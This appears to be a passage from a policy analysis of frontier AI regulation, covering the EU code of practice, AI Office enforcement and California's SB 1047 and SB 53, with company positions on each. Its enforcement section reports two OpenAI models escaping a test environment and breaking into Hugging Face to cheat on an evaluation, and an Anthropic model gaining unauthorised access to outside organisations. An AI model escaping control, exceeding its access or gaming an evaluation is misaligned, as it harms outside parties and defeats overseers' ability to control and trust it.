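The code also requires independent evaluation, a much stronger demand than anything in the voluntary commitments. A company can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harms. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul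 commitments. The regulator sees that decision and can challenge it, while the public may see only a summary.

The list of risks that companies must assess shrank during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. By the third, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies might consider, and members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission. The final text requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, but it does not restore discrimination to those four.

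Companies were pressing for a lighter code at the time. In February 2025, a senior Google executive called the draft a step in the wrong direction, and Meta said it would not sign the code as it stood. Neither statement proves that the companies secured this change, and their best-known complaints were about other parts of the text, such as copyright.

### Who signed, and their reasons

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it.

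OpenAI explained most fully a year later why it had signed the code. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says that the company "contributed to and endorsed" the code because workable rules help people benefit from AI safely. OpenAI added that it had written a separate governance framework to show how its practices align with the code. Soon after signing, in August 2025, it asked California to count signing the code as compliance with state rules. Anthropic said that the code advanced principles it had long supported, namely transparency, safety and accountability, and compared the code's requirements to its existing practices.

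Google signed but made its reservations public. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the final code was better than earlier versions, but that it and the Act could still slow the development of AI in Europe. He worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said that the company wanted to find a way to be supportive and that it welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Amazon said little in public about its reasons for signing.

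xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". In his view, the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

The similarity between each company's existing framework and the code does not explain these choices. METR found Meta's framework more complete than xAI's, yet xAI accepted the safety chapter and Meta did not. Meta was therefore probably less concerned about the work of writing such a document than about the consequences of answering to a regulator for it. If the Commission ordered Meta to withdraw a model such as Llama, the company could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

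Signing the code is also weaker evidence of support for regulation than it may seem, because even a company that disliked the Act had good reason to sign. The Act binds every developer that offers a model in the EU, whether or not it signs. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, while a company that refused would have to prove compliance by other means.

### Enforcement since August 2026

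The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and require companies to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Officials can use these powers before any harm occurs. Stan (2026) reported that the responsible unit had only 36 staff.

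In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. But a headline from the news site Euractiv said OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act.

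The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He wrote that it now expected companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

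The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. Anthropic's involved a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised reporting by Euronews. The Office could then use its legal powers to demand more, which no one could have done under the White House or Seoul commitments.

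*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt is that the Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If that exclusion applies, a model could cause serious harm during a company's own tests without triggering the duties that would apply after its release.

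Even where the Act clearly applies, the AI Office depends heavily on the companies' own definitions. Martino Lena (2026) pointed out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposed a public taxonomy that would expose these choices without dictating them. Hungary has suggested going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

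### The delay, and whom it helps

In mid-2025, Alphabet, Meta and Mistral were among the companies asking the Commission to delay the Act. Kaplan, explaining Meta's refusal to sign the code, cited a letter in which more than forty large European businesses had asked the Commission to "stop the clock". The Commission said there would be no pause, but in November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, and the EU later adopted a delay to the high-risk rules. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate, as 高 reported. The amendments also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown.

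The omnibus kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement against general-purpose models, so frontier developers still face their main duties. In 2022 and 2023, several of them, including Google and Microsoft, had argued that the strictest requirements should fall on whoever applied AI to a high-risk use. The EU has now postponed those requirements. This is awkward for the companies' argument because, until the requirements take effect, the EU relies more on the duties on the model itself, which the companies had tried to reduce.

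OpenAI did not mention the delay in its July 2026 post, published two days before enforcement began. It asked for rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and flexible enough to change with the technology, which is compatible with either a stronger or a weaker Act. Civil society groups made a more definite request in November, when they urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

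## California's SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, two months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. His bill was much narrower than the Act and dealt only with catastrophes: mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, equally costly damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a human did them, and threats of comparable severity. Under the bill, a model had a "hazardous capability" if it made such a harm significantly easier to cause.

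### What the bill required

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and any others likely to perform about as well. By June, legislators had added a cost test, so a new model was covered only if it also used more than $100 million of computing power.

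Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, even after other people had modified the model. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and escaped most of the other duties. If it could not, it had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down promptly every copy under its control;
- write and follow a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework, with tests that outsiders could repeat;
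- report safety incidents within 72 hours;
- certify each year that it was complying.

It also could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards, review the companies' certifications and accredit auditors. However, the original bill required outside audits only "as appropriate".

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. A court could order a model's deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but it could impose fines without either. Anthropic objected mainly to this enforcement before harm had occurred.

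The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then made it stricter, and explained its amendments in an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before it could release a model. The committee also changed the requirement to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk into an outright ban, and removed the exemption for models that a developer certified as safe. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that a developer had to decide whether a model was safe before training it, but could not test it until afterwards.

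Other amendments helped the companies. For example, developers no longer had to be able to shut down copies of a model outside their control. The committee estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold, so the law might not have applied to any existing model at first.

### Anthropic's case for deterrence

In its "Support If Amended" letter of 23 July, Anthropic accepted the bill's aim. It wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that its own safety framework had been a reasonable burden. It wanted the law to require every developer of a covered model to publish a safety framework and be honest about following it, but not to let the state decide what the framework should contain. Under this proposal, if a defect in the framework contributed to a catastrophe, the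 developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic called this approach deterrence. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might require the wrong ones. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the company's framework, and applying it to a product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". Liability would let the companies, which know their models best, choose their own precautions, and would require no new agency. Companies that doubted the danger could ignore it, but they would risk being held liable if harm followed.

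The letter also explained why a developer should answer for what its customers do. A developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, while a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using one of its laptops to plan one.

Deterrence works poorly, however, when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. In an invented example, a precaution reduces the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $2 billion to society. A company with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution is worth only $200 million to the company. If H is the harm, W the company's wealth and d the reduction in probability, society should be willing to pay up to dH, but the company has a financial reason to pay only up to

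d × min(H, W).

The state can close this gap by fining companies before any harm occurs, if it knows which precautions to require. Anthropic doubted that the state knew this. Someone who shares that doubt may still prefer imperfect rules to a lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack.

### What the legislature granted

Anthropic asked for six major changes and nine minor ones, and promised support only if the legislature made all of them. Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August. Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares Anthropic's requests with Calvin's account and with the list of unmet requests that Anthropic sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. "Fine-tuning" means training an existing model further.

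| Anthropic's request | The bill after the August amendments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat; court orders still possible before harm | Partly granted |
| Let the quality of a protocol count in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | Included; "reasonable care" also replaces "reasonable assurance" throughout | Granted |
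| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency only raise the threshold for coverage | No division, but the agency also issues safety guidance and binding rules for auditors | Partly granted |
| Delete the duty to charge all customers uniform prices | Deleted | Granted |
| Delete the duty of cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Duty remains | Refused |
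| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of a protocol | Broader protection remains | Refused |
| Demand less exact and repeatable testing plans | Developers record specific tests before release instead of before training | Partly granted |
| Remove wording that might prevent outside testing of an untested model | No change in Calvin's overview | Unclear |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | No new criminal liability | Granted |
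| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete its catch-all clause | Neither change in Calvin's overview | Unclear |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Developers publish it and also send it to the attorney general, who can demand the full text | Partly granted |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors may use the developer's reporting system | Partly granted |
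| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only if fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | A fixed minimum of $10 million | Partly granted |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | No explicit mention of deletion or shutdown as a remedy | Partly granted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Refused |

The amendment restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could have penalised a company for lying about its protocol even if nobody was in danger. According to Calvin, the amended bill let the state fine a developer only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The legislature also strengthened the audits, which Anthropic had not asked it to remove. Auditors would have to follow state rules and could face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

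Not all of these changes came from Anthropic. Calvin also credited academics, open-source developers and other companies, and attributed the end of uniform pricing to feedback from startups and larger companies.

### "Likely outweigh"

In his letter to Newsom, Amodei described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", mainly because it required companies to publish protocols and linked the quality of those protocols to liability. He thought companies like his own could meet the cost of compliance.

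Amodei still had concerns about pre-harm enforcement. State rules for auditors, combined with the bill's general duty of reasonable care, might bring back the detailed requirements that Anthropic opposed. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before harm had occurred. He thought these burdens were manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

Two other passages help in judging what Anthropic did later. Anthropic warned that disclosure alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so it argued that the law should add "harder incentives". It also wrote that more prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two or three years, that is, in 2026 or 2027.

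### OpenAI's case for federal action

On the same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the relevant expertise, and that states trying to build their own expertise would compete for scarce specialists. OpenAI also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

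Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing safety protocols, but it didn't ask for any change to what the protocols required. Wiener called the warning about companies leaving the state a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

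OpenAI had a reasonable point about expertise, and Anthropic agreed that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government. But Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, and OpenAI did not propose a federal law as demanding as SB 1047. It listed three federal bills it supported: one to give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, one to widen researchers' access to computing power, and one on AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or withhold a dangerous one. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had told the Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable systems.

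Two days later, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo attacked the letter in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They wrote that the federal measures OpenAI cited would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and that if Congress ever did pass a serious law, it could override California's. They also alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, so they were hardly neutral, but their argument about the federal bills doesn't depend on their credibility.

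### Meta, Google and the trade associations

Meta had written to Wiener in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objected that the bill required companies to meet standards that did not exist and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Wiener answered that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source models.

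Meta's first objection is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul a month earlier to assess its models against risk thresholds. The difference is that under SB 1047, a state office could have judged Meta's tests.

The second objection was stronger. The June version held the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as the bill's threshold for new models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection itself doubted that developers could guarantee a model's safety after that much fine-tuning. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Anyone who downloaded Llama might therefore remove its safeguards with little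 computing power, and Meta would still be responsible. The August amendments narrowed this liability to harms that the original model had caused or "materially enabled", but Meta would still have been responsible for the model if the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The same facts are also an argument for the bill, since safeguards that are easy to remove offer little protection once a dangerous model is public.

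Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024). It is uncertain whether Google formally registered as "oppose unless amended". The Assembly committee's June list gave that label to two trade associations, BSA and California Life Sciences, and did not mention Google.

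A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill after the August amendments. The Chamber's *Floor Alert*, a notice asking legislators to vote no, argued that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. The coalition wanted a national approach instead, and said this was why many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. But those companies had agreed that the commitments would last only until regulation replaced them, so the coalition was using a temporary substitute for regulation as a reason not to regulate. Its members could reply that they had expected the regulation to be federal, although the commitments did not specify federal rules.

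Wiener drew the opposite conclusion from the same promises, writing that the bill asked large laboratories "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*). He was right about testing, safety frameworks and, for signatories of the Seoul text, withholding a model whose risks they could not control. But the companies had never promised to accept state-accredited auditors, court orders or greater liability. As Saunders and Kokotajlo put it, the main difference was that the bill would make developers show the public that they were keeping their commitments, and hold them accountable if they did not.

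### Support from Musk and from employees

Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly voted, writing on X that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it. Musk had called for AI regulation for years, and the bill would have covered xAI's models once they were large enough. It would also have covered OpenAI, which he was then suing, so the endorsement is consistent with both concern about safety and a wish to burden a rival.

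On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for these dangers and take reasonable precautions. Some publicly contradicted their employers. The signatories were a small fraction of the companies' staff, but their statement suggests that some people with technical knowledge of frontier models thought the bill practical.

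### Workable or weakened

Anthropic's amendments can be read as making the bill workable. Some of them removed provisions that had little to do with catastrophes, such as the rule on prices. Others corrected practical mistakes, since a developer can't list every test before a training run that lasts months. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes but still wanted the amended bill to become law.

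Anthropic had also predicted that its changes would win over opponents, but there is little sign that they did. OpenAI declared its opposition six days after the amendments. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from another group of trade associations, still objected to burdensome costs and uncertainty about which models the bill covered. The Assembly passed the bill 49–15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate then approved the final version 29–9, a narrower margin than in May. The legislature had adopted only some of Anthropic's requests, but companies that wanted no state law on frontier models would probably have opposed the bill even if it had adopted all of them.

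The other reading, that the amendments removed the bill's force, fits what Anthropic requested better than what it got. Suppose a developer published a protocol whose tests could never detect a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Under the July bill, the attorney general could have sought a fine because the protocol did not give reasonable assurance of safety. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could not have challenged the protocol's contents until a catastrophe was imminent or had already happened.

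The August compromise fell between these two and kept a limited power to block a model's release. The state could no longer have fined the developer at that stage, but an auditor would have had to check whether the developer was taking reasonable care, and the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. The amended bill also still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

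Anthropic's second letter is evidence that it wanted to do more than weaken the bill. The legislature had not made all the changes Anthropic requested, so the company could have withheld its approval without breaking its word. Instead, a week before the Assembly vote, it told the governor that a stricter bill than the one it had proposed was probably worth having. That made the letter a fairly credible signal, though Amodei hedged it. The letter was also compatible with self-interest, because Anthropic already had a safety framework and the bill would have forced rivals without one to adopt one.

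### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether people used a model in high-risk settings, and for applying strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

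Newsom's objections to the bill were close to the trade associations' arguments. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had complained that the bill used computing power and cost to measure danger, and that it regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that California might well need its own law if Congress did not act, as long as the law rested on evidence. He did not adopt OpenAI's view that states should leave frontier models to the federal government.

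His first objection is hard to reconcile with the opponents' other demands. A bill that covered smaller models would have applied to the startups that many of them said they wanted to protect. His second objection is weak for the dangers SB 1047 addressed, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it for writing emails.

In a statement from his office, Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity" but said the debate had forced the major laboratories to be specific about their protections. Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise him on frontier models, and Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

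## California's SB 53, 2025

The experts Newsom appointed after his veto published their final report on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. It endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which companies should publish how they assess and reduce dangers, report serious incidents, and leave employees free to raise concerns. The report cited tobacco companies, which had hidden their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a warning. It also called independent risk assessment essential, because developers alone cannot fully understand the dangers of their own models.

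Wiener's SB 53 originally covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers, and the Senate passed it 37–0. On 8 July he amended it to add duties based on the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) made the bill stricter at a hearing on 16 July, and legislators weakened it in early September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29–8, close to SB 1047's 29–9. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal framework.

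### What the law requires

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Any company that trains one must report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
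- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

These duties concern catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

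A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer about the controls on it, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This type of incident has no close parallel in earlier laws, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

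The new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public safety even if the company has broken no law. A salesperson who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, even if nobody was harmed. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than the final version of SB 1047, which would have allowed fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. But SB 53 doesn't let the state reject a weak framework or stop a release, and it creates no new liability for harm. It also gives companies a reason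 to keep their commitments vague, since they can be penalized for breaking them.

### What legislators removed

The table compares the bill after the July hearing with the September version that became law. The last column shows whether a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had requested the change in its July "oppose unless amended" letter. The coalition was responding to the 8 July text, which the committee later made stricter.

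| Provision | July | September | Requested in the July letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None | No; the committee added them later |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state | Only a general request for less detailed disclosure |
| Safety framework | Described "in specific detail" | Describes the developer's approach | Yes |
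| Reasons for releasing a model | Published | Not required | Yes, in effect; it wanted only a short summary of evaluations |
| Who can change which companies the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from a state department | Yes |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Only a general request for narrower definitions |
| A model's first crossing of a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable | No; the committee added this later |
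| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected | No; it proposed a different legal term that would still cover them |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | No; it opposed thresholds based on a developer's size |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | No; it asked for 60 days to correct violations |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said in its September analysis that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it did not link each change to an opponent. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributed the softer disclosure rules partly to the technology industry. The coalition's letter accounts for only some of the cuts. Companies may have requested the others in private, or Wiener may have offered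 them to avoid a second veto.

The change in fines left companies worse off in some cases. Under the July version, a developer that unknowingly published a document late, without endangering anyone, faced a fine of at most $10,000 and had 30 days to correct a first violation. The September version dropped both protections and set a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. The coalition complained that a paperwork error might now cost $1 million.

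The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators removed the audits in one round of amendments and made the internal-use assessments confidential in the next. The audits would have checked whether a developer had substantially followed its framework and whether any part of the framework was too unclear for an auditor to tell. The second check would have exposed the vague promises that the law otherwise encourages. In July the committee had compared companies without outside auditors to students who grade their own exams. It had set the audits to start in 2030 because few qualified auditors existed, so removing them saved companies no money in the law's first four years.

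Newsom's experts had recommended independent evaluation of the models. Even the July version of the bill required only audits of compliance, and the final law requires neither.

The secrecy of internal-use assessments matters because the public reports cover only released models, and a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it. The committee noted in July that the most serious risks may appear well before release. The coalition had a fair concern that detailed disclosures could help attackers, but the July version already let developers redact information to protect security or trade secrets. In September the coalition still objected to sending the state summaries every three months, although the bill now required only confidential ones. It quoted a warning from Newsom's experts about disclosing specific vulnerabilities, but that warning concerned wide disclosure.

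The coalition acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but kept its position. It still wanted the law to cover smaller developers with dangerous models, and Newsom's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. The demand is consistent with concern about safety, but also with a large company wanting to burden smaller rivals or to get startups to fight the bill. The Chamber of Progress, another trade association, opposed the bill partly because of the burden on startups. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

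### OpenAI's letter of 11 August

Chris Lehane sent OpenAI's letter to Newsom when the bill still contained the audits and the public assessments of internal use. He did not name SB 53, but he referred to requirements "being contemplated in California" for frontier models, and SB 53 was the main bill on that subject. He proposed that a developer count as compliant if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code or entered into "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

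OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models for national security risks. Lehane's proposal would therefore have let OpenAI meet California's requirements almost immediately, without doing anything new.

The option a developer chose would have determined how much of SB 53 still applied to it. A company that signed the EU code would have had similar duties, and stricter ones on independent evaluation. But it would have owed them to the AI Office in Brussels, and Californians might have seen only summaries. California's attorney general could not have fined the company for violating its own framework, and the audits planned for 2030 would not have applied.

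A company that chose the federal agreement might have been freed from all of these duties. Lehane did not say what such an agreement must contain, beyond being "safety-oriented". It could have covered a few tests for national security risks without requiring a published framework or incident reports, or setting penalties. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code, could have used this option too. For a company with such an agreement, little of SB 53 would have remained except the public computing cluster and perhaps the whistleblower protections. Lehane did not say whether "state requirements" included those protections.

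Miles Brundage, who had co-written the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers while at OpenAI, criticized the letter, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. Critics objected that signing a code is not the same as obeying it, and that California would have had no way to check compliance. They also said that OpenAI could leave its agreement with CAISI at any time, and that the company had not proposed a federal law as ambitious as SB 53. Some also read a line about a liability regime driving companies out of California as a threat that OpenAI would leave, which is doubtful because the sentence is about smaller developers and startups.

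OpenAI (2025) defended the request in a post the next day. The company warned that a patchwork of state rules, drawn from about 1,000 bills then before legislatures, could slow innovation without improving safety. It said small companies would struggle to pay for compliance, and Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws that burdened their American competitors. In the letter, Lehane had also argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, including tests that require sensitive information.

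Lehane was right about testing, but SB 53 did not require California to test any models. It also already exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue. Wanting to avoid duplicate reports was reasonable, but a company that wanted only that could have asked California to accept documents prepared for the EU. Lehane's federal option went much further, since it would have replaced specific legal duties with an agreement whose terms were unspecified.

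Legislators adopted a stricter form of the idea in September. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of state requirements only if it is at least as strict and aims to reduce catastrophic risk. The committee thought this might lead to a national standard for incident reporting. It is unknown whether OpenAI's letter prompted the clause.

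### Praise after the signing

OpenAI said it was "pleased" that the signed law created a path toward harmonization with the federal government. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Meta's spokesperson wrote that the company supported balanced regulation and that the law was "a positive step in that direction". KQED concluded that other developers had supported Wiener's effort this time. However, Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* cited Politico's report that neither company had openly championed the bill.

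The timing favours the cautious reading. Meta registered no position while legislators could still change the bill, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, of which Meta is a member, urged Newsom to veto it. Meta may have disagreed with the association or been satisfied by the September cuts, but it did not say so publicly when that could have helped the bill, and it gave up nothing by praising it. OpenAI went further the next year by asking California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

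### Whether Anthropic's endorsement was costly

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the September list of supporters. The committee took the bill's original $100 million revenue threshold from a proposal for transparency rules that Anthropic published on 7 July.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but it supported a state law in the meantime because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that without the law, competition might lead companies to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes.

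The company also wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It had a safety framework and published detailed reports on its models, so compliance would require little new work. On 19 December it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Even the maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company of this size, since it is 0.2% of the revenue at which the main duties begin.

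Anthropic did give up some freedom, because the state could now enforce a promise that had been voluntary. But a company can still weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change. The law therefore protects disclosure from competitive pressure much better than it protects the safety measures themselves.

The endorsement also carried some political risk. Anthropic broke with the main trade associations and OpenAI five days before the final vote, when Newsom might still have vetoed the bill. It probably gained little advantage over its largest rivals, since it said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had similar practices. Companies with weaker frameworks, such as xAI, had more to change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the lighter treatment of small companies, saying Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling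 competition", as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported.

Anthropic had proposed that SB 1047 include published frameworks, penalties for ignoring or misrepresenting them, and liability if a defective framework contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 closely resembled the first two parts of that proposal but left out the liability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although it had warned in 2024 that disclosure alone was not enough.

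In its endorsement, Anthropic warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and said that developers should disclose more about their tests and regulators should have the power to update the rules. The last two changes would have reversed cuts that legislators had just made, and both would have applied to Anthropic as much as to its rivals. But Anthropic offered them as future work and did not make its support depend on them. It did not ask legislators to restore the audits, which would have cost it more than anything left in the bill.

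## New York's RAISE Act and the money spent around it

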